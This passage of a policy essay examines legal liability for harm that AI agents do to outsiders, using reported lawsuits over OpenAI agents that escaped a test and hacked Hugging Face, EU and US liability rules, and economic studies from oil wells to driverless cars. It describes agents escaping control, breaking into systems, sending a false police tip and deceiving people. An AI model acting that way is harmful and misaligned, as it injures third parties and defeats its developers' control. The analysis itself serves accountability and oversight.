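LASST must also show that it was injured itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the hack. A similar injury was enough in 2023, when the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna under the same law because the association's staff had spent time responding to one of Aetna's policies.

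The suit asks for a court order and legal fees but no damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without permission, including through its agents. It would also ban a broader category of practices that LASST calls unfair. This second ban may matter more, because if agents escaped again, OpenAI could say that it hadn't known. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit", as Ordonez and Zahn (2026) report in *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

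California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a stronger case on November 16, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which broadly means an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. The state argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A state can bring a nuisance claim without an individual victim, which makes such claims useful for harm spread across many people. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. Cities and counties in California used it successfully against makers of lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioids in 2021.

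California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state's best evidence may be OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered a subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). A small company suing on its own could have a much harder time getting records than the state has had, at least until a judge orders their release.

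OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack. The reply might persuade a judge that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, although a problem the whole industry knows about is also easier to foresee.

California wants a court to change OpenAI's practices, take the profits from the risky ones and impose fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine depends on what counts as a violation. Counting 80 incidents would make it $200,000, while counting 700 attacking agents would make it $1.75 million. Fines for misleading statements can be much larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. The profits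 are even harder to estimate because the test itself had no customers.

Neither lawsuit seeks compensation for Hugging Face. A large fine would still give OpenAI a reason to be careful, because its incentive depends on how much it pays, not who receives the money.

Both cases are at an early stage, and the normal 30-day period for answering California's complaint had not ended by early December. Other cases could follow. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

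### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has replaced its 1985 rules on defective products with a Product Liability Directive that applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so European courts won't have to decide whether a model is a service. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

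Liability is strict, so a victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Victims who present a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be true. Companies can't use contracts to escape these rules. They can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for advanced AI, because its makers often can't explain its behaviour.

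The directive gives strangers the same rights as buyers, but only if they are individuals rather than companies. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes and purely financial losses. The marketplace could not claim under the directive because it is a company and the data it lost was business data. If the agent had also destroyed family photos that customers stored on the site, those customers could claim. The gym-goer who lost a place on a waitlist could not, because they suffered no injury, property damage or data loss.

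The marketplace would have to rely on national law, which varies. German law, for instance, generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness, while French law is more generous. A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped by making fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, for companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's behaviour. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

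### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration has made lawsuits central to its policy on AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to ensure that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip to the police, the government's new AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

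A good argument for relying on liability is that a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find out which precautions work, while a regulator has to know this to write rules. Sharkey adds that lawsuits reveal information about risks, which regulators can later use to write better rules. But Sharkey's model is medicine, where companies face lawsuits and also government review before they can sell a drug.

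The administration's position also depends on existing law to make developers pay, but the marketplace's case shows how often it might not. Making Bessent's statement true would probably require new legislation. Members of Congress have proposed several versions, but Congress has passed none.

| Proposal | Who would pay | When they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senators Hawley and Durbin, 2025) | Developers, and sometimes deployers | When a defective or badly designed system causes harm, or the developer failed to warn of a danger |
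| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senators Hawley and Murphy, 2026) | Developers and operators of agents | When an agent hacks somebody and the developer had not put reasonable limits on its hacking abilities |
| CLAIM Act draft (Representative Trahan, 2026) | Developers | When an agent causes harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act draft (2026) | Developers | When a model takes unintended action against a third party |

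The CLAIM Act would help the marketplace most clearly. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. If the marketplace no longer had to prove carelessness, its chance of winning might rise from 50% to 80%. With the same division of blame, the developer's expected bill would rise from $240,000 to $384,000, and the developer would buy the precaution. The SAFE AI Act draft, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), also directly targets harm to third parties. It covers unintended actions, so it addresses the cases where Weil fears that nobody is liable.

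The Hawley–Murphy bill covers less because it concerns hacking. It would apply to the break-ins at Hugging Face and the marketplace, but probably not to the false police tip or the emails that wasted people's time. It would allow criminal charges as well as civil suits, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Because the bill depends on reasonable limits, courts would also have to decide how much restraint is enough.

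The AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI is a product, as *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, explains. Plaintiffs would still face some of the difficulty of proving negligence, because the bill has a clause about "failure to exercise reasonable care", quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, mentions harm to businesses in its headings but lists only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals as able to sue. The marketplace might therefore have to persuade an attorney general to act for it.

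The bill would cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, including those between developers and deployers. If a developer were insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the victim could collect from the deployer, which could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would give deployers a reason to check whether a developer could pay for an accident before they built a business on its model.

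## What liability did to safety in other industries and in automated driving

The bills in Congress are based on the assumption that companies become more careful when they expect to pay for more of the harm they cause. Economists have tested that assumption in industries where a new law or ruling changed what some firms had to pay. They usually compare how the affected firms and similar unaffected firms changed after it took effect, and attribute the difference to the law or ruling. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

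### Oil producers that could not pay

The best evidence concerns judgment-proof firms. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied oil and gas producers in Texas, most of them tiny. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement, because an open well can leak into groundwater. If the owner goes out of business first, the state has to plug the well, and people nearby live with the risk until it does. According to Boomhower's 2015 thesis, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, these orphan wells caused 17% of the groundwater contamination that Texas traced to oil and gas between 1983 and 2008.

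The thesis also reports a rare direct measurement of the share of harm that companies bear, or something close to it. In 2001 and 2002, Texas collected only a third of the fines it imposed for breaking oil and gas rules. It usually failed to collect the rest because the company had closed and had no assets.

A law passed in June 2001 required every producer to post a bond, which most bought from an insurer. The insurer promises to pay the state, up to a limit, if the company fails to clean up. A company with ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. A financially sound company would typically pay a 2% premium, or $500 a year, while insurers might charge a weak company with a bad record 15%, or $3,750 a year.

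Companies had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had set each company's renewal month long before, so Boomhower could compare companies that already had a bond with similar ones whose renewal was not yet due. The results below come mainly from Boomhower's online appendix.

| Outcome | Change with the bond requirement |
|---|---|
| Companies leaving the industry | 5 to 7 percentage points more, on a normal rate of about 10% a year |
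| Output of the smallest 80% of companies | About 5% lower |
| Wells orphaned per lease, among companies that left | 65% lower |
| Violations of water-protection rules | 22% to 24% lower |
| Well blowouts per active drilling rig | 69% lower, or 51% compared with Louisiana |

The first two results are more secure than the others. Environmental accidents are rare, so Boomhower had to compare several years before the law with several years after it, and something else might have changed in the meantime. The Texas regulator also changed eight other rules in 2001 and 2002, most of them procedural. When Boomhower used Louisiana, which had no such reform, as a comparison, the estimated fall in orphaning was almost the same, but the estimated fall in blowouts was smaller.

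Large companies are probably the most convincing comparison. They could already pay for their accidents, so a bond should have made little difference to them. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that after the law, violations fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. A change in oil technology or in how strict inspectors were could explain this pattern only if it affected just the small companies.

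Part of the improvement came because the bond drove bad operators out. In 2002, 28% of the smallest fifth of companies left the industry, up from about 17% the year before, while departures among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. The companies that left had 42% more violations per well than those that stayed, and larger firms with better records took over most of the production. But violations per well also fell by 16% among the companies that stayed, compared with 19% overall (these figures are from the thesis, and the published estimates differ somewhat), so the bond seems to have changed both which companies survived and how they behaved.

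The bonds were small compared with the damage. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the typical cost of plugging a well today at $20,000 to $180,000, so a $25,000 bond for ten wells covers at most an eighth of the cost. Even a modest financial requirement can apparently have a large effect when an insurer has to decide whom to trust.

It also lets solvent companies avoid plugging an ageing well by selling it to a company that may never plug it. The NBER article describes research by Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman on hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, including Texas, between 1992 and 2023. Five years after a sale, non-producing wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that hadn't, and those sold to small companies were the least likely. Some of this difference may be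 due to the wells rather than the buyers, because companies tend to sell their least valuable wells. Small operators can also have lower costs, which let them run a poor well profitably. But an AI developer facing large damages would have the same incentive to license its riskiest agent to a company with too few assets to pay them.

### Parents and their subsidiaries

In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) studied a case where companies' share of the harm they caused went down, rather than up as in Texas. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million each. Before 1998, if a subsidiary couldn't pay, some federal courts held its parent company liable when the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only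 if it had run the polluting site itself.

The ruling changed little for about half of the plants in the study, because courts in their regions already protected parent companies. Akey and Appel compared these plants with the rest, including plants with the same parent or using the same chemicals. Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground. They also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment barely moved, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more activity.

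Investors seem to have understood what the case was worth to parent companies, as shares in the most exposed ones rose by about 1% more than expected around the time of the oral arguments. If the waste had the same effects as it has had elsewhere, people living near the plants suffered worse health and lower house prices.

The plants report their own emissions, although the government audits them and can punish false reports. A more serious problem is that plants in regions with broad parental liability were already doing more than the others to prevent pollution. This is consistent with liability working, but it could also mean that the regions differed in other ways. The government may also have stopped pursuing subsidiaries close to bankruptcy once it could no longer hold their parent companies liable. The study measures pounds of waste, not illness or net benefit. Oxford Law Blogs (2019),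 describing the research, explains that limited liability may encourage investment and growth even as it weakens the incentive to limit emissions.

The effect of 5% to 9% looks small next to the Texas results partly because the ruling mattered only where a subsidiary might be unable to pay, and most plants in the average did not face that risk. The increase in pollution was concentrated among the less solvent subsidiaries. Other waste disposal rules also stayed in force.

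In 2008, the *Apex Oil* decision moved liability the other way by making it harder for companies to escape certain clean-up duties through bankruptcy. *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* found that financially stressed firms with such duties then had to pay more to borrow, did more to prevent pollution and released less of it. Among heavy polluters close to bankruptcy, toxic releases fell by about 19%. Laura Starks, who discussed the study at a conference, questioned whether a reduction that large was plausible. The ruling came during a deep recession, and a new administration began enforcing pollution rules more strictly soon afterwards. Both could have affected heavy polluters more than light ones. The direction of the effect agrees with the other studies, but the 19% estimate deserves little weight.

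### Who insures the petrol station

Underground fuel tanks leak into water supplies, and the petrol stations that own them are often too small to pay for the damage. From the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up and compensate third parties. Michigan and Illinois created state funds to meet this requirement, which paid for leaks without charging more for risky tanks. Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* reports that both funds were insolvent by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund and left owners to buy private insurance.

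*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, by Yin, Kunreuther and Matthew White, followed individual stations over fourteen years. Michigan's switch to private insurance reduced the frequency of leaks by more than 20%. Over eight years, the state avoided more than 3,000 leaks and over $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental harm, or about $130,000 per leak. Insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners closed or replaced them before they leaked.

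Only one state made the switch, so anything else that changed in Michigan at the time could have contributed. The count also misses leaks that never came to light. Owners who feared a higher premium might have been less likely to report a leak than owners covered by a generous state fund, which would make private insurance look more effective than it was.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, argue that insurance can work where fines and safety mandates don't, because small firms escape fines by going bankrupt and ignore mandates that regulators can't enforce. According to Boomhower's thesis, Yin and colleagues found fewer tank leaks in seven states after tank owners had to buy private insurance. Their study used statewide totals, so it can't show whether owners took better care of their tanks or the worst stations closed.

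Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's pricing and monitoring more than offset this carelessness. The Michigan evidence is consistent with that argument. Stations had cover both before and after the change, which affected whether the price depended on the risk. The evidence therefore supports charging by risk, but not a compulsory scheme in which every company pays the same premium. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt third parties, where buyers exert the least pressure.

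### When pilots paid more, fewer planes crashed

Holding manufacturers liable for accidents doesn't always improve safety. Before 1994, people in the United States could sue the makers of small aircraft over planes built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act ended most of those claims once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that age limit to separate the effect of the law from other changes in flying. They estimated that ending the makers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%, according to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013).

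When the maker no longer pays for a crash, the owner and the pilot have more to lose. Owners and pilots flew a little less, avoided some riskier kinds of flying and retired some older planes. Accidents that depended on the pilot rather than on mechanical failure fell most clearly. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's own account, points out that a shift in liability normally changes both the product and how people use it. Here the planes already existed, so their makers could do little to redesign them. The study therefore isolates the response of users unusually well, but it doesn't show whether less liability would lead manufacturers to design worse planes in future.

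The main threat to the estimate is that planes over 18 years old might have become safer than younger ones for some unrelated reason. Part of the reduction also came from people flying less, though they presumably would have preferred to fly more.

The law's exception for people injured on the ground matters more to outsiders than either point. AVweb's *GARA* lists them among those who could still sue the manufacturer. The law reduced manufacturers' liability to pilots and most passengers, but people on the ground kept their rights and also benefited from fewer crashes. So the study supports making sure that whoever operates a machine has something to lose from an accident, but not reducing manufacturers' liability to bystanders, who have no control over how carefully a plane is flown.

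The aircraft study measures much the same response that De Chiara and colleagues' model predicts for physicians. AI agents also have operators, who might respond in the same way. Andrew, for example, might have asked his agent whose booking it was about to cancel if he had expected to pay for part of the harm.

### A few cents' worth of Teflon

In the 1980s, a small company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained Teflon from DuPont. The implants broke down and injured patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont eventually won, after about a decade and more than $40 million in legal costs. By then, it and other large suppliers had stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

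Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, which didn't depend on the same suppliers. Implant patenting fell by about a third relative to patenting for the other devices. The suppliers' own patenting on polymers didn't fall significantly, because implants were a negligible part of their business and they could stop supplying implant makers. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most lawsuits over implants.

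DuPont received a tiny share of the gain from each implant but faced a very large share of any loss. As in the opening example on catastrophic risk, a firm in that position is too cautious even if its product does more good than harm. DuPont also had little control over how Vitek designed the implants, so the threat of lawsuits couldn't make them much safer, and DuPont could respond only by leaving the market.

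Galasso and Luo's comparison can't fully exclude the effects of other troubles implants had in the same years, including lawsuits over silicone breast implants and stricter regulation. Patents are also a poor measure of benefit to patients, and some of the missing implants might have been as bad as Vitek's. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo later found that after lawsuits over medical devices, the companies sued and others making similar devices introduced fewer new products, but patenting didn't slow down. Neither study compares the harm avoided with the benefits lost.

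How far the result applies to AI depends on which suppliers resemble DuPont. A cloud company that rents out computers and a volunteer whose free code ends up inside an agent both resemble it closely, because they have a small share of the gain and almost no control. The developer of the underlying model has much more control over what an agent does and earns much more from it. But a developer that faced unlimited claims over medical uses, for example, might refuse to sell to medical companies, and the patients who lost out would be hard to count.

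### Driverless taxis, mile by mile

Automated driving is the one AI service for which researchers can count injuries to outsiders and compare them with those human drivers cause. A passenger names a destination, and the car chooses how to get there, sharing the road with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who never agreed to take part. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States.

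Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They built the human benchmark from police reports and traffic counts, left out motorways, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

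| Crashes involving | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| An injured pedestrian | 92% fewer |
| An injured cyclist | 82% fewer |
| An injured motorcyclist | 82% fewer |
| A suspected serious injury or a death | 85% fewer |

Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, are similar. The researchers all worked for Waymo, which calls for some caution. But a journal reviewed the study, federal rules require the company to report its crashes, and it publishes the data, so others can redo the calculation. People often don't report minor injuries to the police, so the researchers had to raise the rate for human drivers by an estimated amount, which makes that comparison less certain. Serious injuries are more likely to be reported, and the result for those is almost as good.

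Automated vehicles have not yet driven enough miles to say much about their death rate. The American average is about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths over the distance in the study. The rate on city streets differs from the national average, but at any plausible rate a fleet could have no deaths, or one, by chance.

Crash counts also miss harm that doesn't involve a crash. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked the streets. That month the company also recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. The blackout is more relevant to other AI services, because copies of the same software can all fail at once, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately.

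### What the insurance claims add

In a second study, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims instead of crashes. These are claims for money that other people make against whoever was responsible for a vehicle. Their benchmark for human drivers drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving, adjusted to the areas where Waymo operates.

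| Type of claim over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Compared only with people driving recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Both injury claims against Waymo were still open when the study appeared. With only two claims, chance could have affected the result considerably. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two is about 0.2 to 7.2, so the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Even the low end would be a large improvement. The study isn't independent, because Swiss Re does business with Waymo and several of the researchers were Waymo employees. But Swiss Re has a reason to be accurate, since an insurer loses money if it gets such numbers wrong.

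Claims also track the share of harm borne more closely than crashes do, because each claim is an attempt to make somebody pay. California requires drivers to carry only $30,000 of insurance for each injured person, and many have few other assets, so they often cannot pay full damages for a serious injury. A driverless company must show the state that it can cover $5 million, and Waymo's parent could pay far more, so a pedestrian injured by a Waymo car has a defendant much better able to pay than an ordinary driver.

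Neither study shows that liability caused the low crash rate, because neither varies what Waymo has to pay. They therefore can't separate the company's fear of lawsuits from its other reasons to be careful. A crash that injures a cyclist usually frightens the passenger too, and a string of such crashes would end the business. The history of Waymo's main rival suggests that the risk of losing the business was a large consideration.

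### Cruise loses its permit

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath. Its software had misclassified the collision. Pulling over is normally considerate after a crash, but here it caused further injuries.

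Cruise showed officials a video of the crash but didn't tell them about the dragging. On October 24, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff.

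Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian was $8 million to $12 million, according to press reports. State and federal penalties, mostly for incomplete or false reports, came to about $2.1 million. General Motors gave up on the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited the cost and the competition, and Cruise might have failed even without the crash. But the direct payments were only roughly a thousandth of what General Motors had invested, so losing the permit was by far the greater threat.

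The company seems to have compensated the pedestrian fairly well, and the payment fell to it because the driver who hit her first was never found. Much of the punishment was for hiding what had happened. Punishing concealment is a useful incentive, since victims can't sue over what they don't know about, but it makes the case weaker evidence of how much the injury itself cost the company.

### Tesla and the bystanders at Key Largo

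Unlike Cruise, Tesla had a driver to blame. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing next to it, neither of whom had bought anything from Tesla. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

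Tesla's Autopilot assists drivers, who are supposed to keep watching the road. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee and one-third to Tesla.

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation for the victims' losses | $129 million |
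| Tesla's third of that | About $43 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | About $243 million |

The verdict requires Tesla to pay nearly twice the value of the whole harm, but without the punitive damages it would owe a third. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Because most of the award is punitive, a reduction on appeal would greatly lower the share Tesla pays.

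One verdict doesn't show what Tesla expects to pay for an average crash. Tesla had won earlier trials over Autopilot in California and settled other cases. If one such case in ten (an invented figure) ended like this one and the rest cost Tesla nothing, its average share would be about 0.19. The evidence was also hard to get. Tesla said it couldn't find important data from the crash, and an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Without that data, the jury might well have accepted that the driver was solely at fault.

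Comparing the two companies' crashes can't show which liability rule works better, because their products, victims and juries all differed. Most AI agents today are more like the Tesla than the taxi, because a person sets the goal and is meant to supervise but often doesn't, and the developer can point to terms that told the person to pay attention. The aircraft study suggests that such operators take more care when they have more to lose. McGee reached for his phone even though he had plenty to lose. According to the victims, he did so partly because Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

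### From roads to agents

The findings about money carry over best to AI. In the Texas result, a company that can close down and leave its liabilities unpaid takes less care than one that can't. That doesn't depend on oil, and some AI companies will be in the same position. The size of the effect doesn't transfer, since nobody knows what share of the harm AI companies bear now or how cheaply they could prevent more of it. In the worked example of a $100 million accident, raising that share from 0.2 to 1 cut the expected harm by 55%. The measured effects of liability range from a few percent among parent companies to more than half for orphan wells, so the example is not unreasonable, but it is unconfirmed.

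In the industries these studies cover, people could also find out what went wrong. Texas has a list of unplugged wells, and a leaking tank eventually contaminates somebody's water. A pedestrian knows that a car hit her. But the gym-goer may never learn that an agent cancelled the booking. Compulsory insurance does little about such harm, because an insurer that receives no claims has no reason to raise the premium.

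Driving also has a human benchmark. Insurers have decades of claims from human motorists, almost every American state requires drivers to carry insurance, and miles driven give a common unit for comparing them with automated cars. No comparable record exists of how often human assistants send false tips, lie to suppliers or take somebody else's place in a queue, so an agent that harms an outsider once in 100,000 tasks might be worse than the person it replaces or much better.

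Comparing an agent's safety with that of human assistants wouldn't require an enormous amount of use. Suppose human assistants wronged an outsider once in 100,000 tasks. If an agent completed 300,000 similar tasks without doing so, we could be about 95% confident that it was safer. A popular agent could do that many in a morning, whereas Waymo needed years to cover its 56.7 million miles. The slow part would be looking for harm afterwards, by checking samples of the agent's work and asking the outsiders it dealt with what had happened to them. Almost nobody currently has a commercial reason to ask. Waymo reports its crashes because the government requires it to. California could take Cruise off the road because the state had issued its permit, but an agent that books gym classes doesn't need one.

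## How AI companies, insurers and investors have responded

A company that needs no permit can still lose customers, investors or insurance. OpenAI risked losing all three after the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face was well known, nobody disputed that OpenAI's agents had done it, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What the break-in cost OpenAI

In early August 2026, OpenAI staff said they had spent 3 million AI-chip hours investigating the attack, with agents searching more than 7 billion log entries. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside experts valued this computing at $4 million to $15 million, with $7 million a safe guess. OpenAI had reported revenue of about $2 billion a month that spring, so $7 million was roughly two and a half hours' revenue. The computing may not have been extra spending, since OpenAI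 could have taken it from its research budget. That would have meant less research, and one of the company's engineers did say that it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

None of this money went to Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Delangue, had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and the agents' full records, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27 (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). If OpenAI earned the 70% margin on computing that Forlini mentions, supplying $100 million of access to its own models would have cost it about $30 million.

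The money OpenAI spent on the investigation is still a cost of carelessness, whoever received it. OpenAI spent more on investigating the attack than Hugging Face lost if the damage was $2.5 million, the lowest guess, and about 7% as much if it was $100 million, the highest. But a company can avoid most of this cost by not investigating, so it is a weak substitute for having to pay damages.

There is little sign that customers left. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that revenue from businesses grew by 32% from June to July (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The public learned of OpenAI's part in the attack only in the second half of July, so most of that growth came too early to show a reaction. In September the company launched a version of ChatGPT for financial firms, developed with Morgan Stanley. Business customers had no strong reason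 to leave, because the attack came from an internal test, not from the product they paid for.

Consumers sometimes reward a company for protecting outsiders. In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI took the Pentagon contract. Within days, Anthropic's Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's American store. But downloading a free app takes little effort, and this dispute was unusually easy to understand, whereas few people could say which company runs its security tests more carefully.

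The reason for delaying the share sale is harder to establish. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" and ruled out 2026. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as saying he is happy to do the necessary safety work as a private company. But *OpenAI's IPO Delay Could Be the Biggest Warning Yet for AI Investors* (Duprey, 2026) appeared on June 26, before the break-in, when AI shares were falling over high valuations and heavy spending. The attack can therefore explain only part of the decision. OpenAI can also raise money privately, so waiting a year doesn't mean going without the money.

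### What share prices can and can't measure

Economists often estimate the cost of a scandal by comparing a company's share price just after the news with the price they would have expected without it. This can't be done for OpenAI, which has no public share price, and the effect on Microsoft, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, would be hard to detect. If the break-in had cut OpenAI's value by 5% from the $852 billion at which investors valued it in March, Microsoft would have lost about $11 billion. That is under 0.4% of Microsoft's own value of some $3 trillion, and its shares often move more than that on a day with no news.

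In February 2023, Google's chatbot gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in an advertisement, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost almost 8% of its market value, or about $100 billion. The mistake hurt nobody, but Microsoft had demonstrated its own AI search engine the day before, and investors seem to have feared that Google was falling behind. This is only one case, but it suggests that investors care a great deal about capability. Harm to third parties has not yet caused a comparable fall in an AI developer's shares.

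Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 came closer to a direct test, because the company had already disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price was above the planned range. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares then rose 17%, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

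Investors could believe in a serious risk of catastrophe and still pay that price. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%. An investor who expected a 10% chance of losing the whole investment would offer about 10% less, or $150 billion less for the entire company. That is smaller than the rise after the listing, which was worth about $255 billion. A discount of that size could easily go unnoticed amid ordinary disagreement about future profits. It would also exclude outsiders' losses.

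### Two pauses and a shelved model

Pausing training probably set OpenAI back more than anything else it did in response to the summer's events. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models to pursue goals (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described this second pause and the controls it had added in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

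A developer that spends $20 billion a year on research computers (an invented figure) would waste about $600 million by leaving them idle for 11 days. OpenAI could have given some of its machines other work, so its cost may have been much lower, but it could still have been many times the cost of the investigation.

Customers probably didn't demand either pause, since neither concerned a product on sale. Legal risk is a more likely explanation, though neither lawsuit over Hugging Face had yet been filed in August, and the first came nine days into the September pause. Political pressure was strong by then, and in July Altman had been on Capitol Hill answering reporters' questions about the attack. OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause, because agents that escape a test ruin its results and can bring down the company's systems, as happened in early July. More than one of these explanations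 may be true, and even if OpenAI gave up two weeks of research to protect its own computers, doing so also protected third parties.

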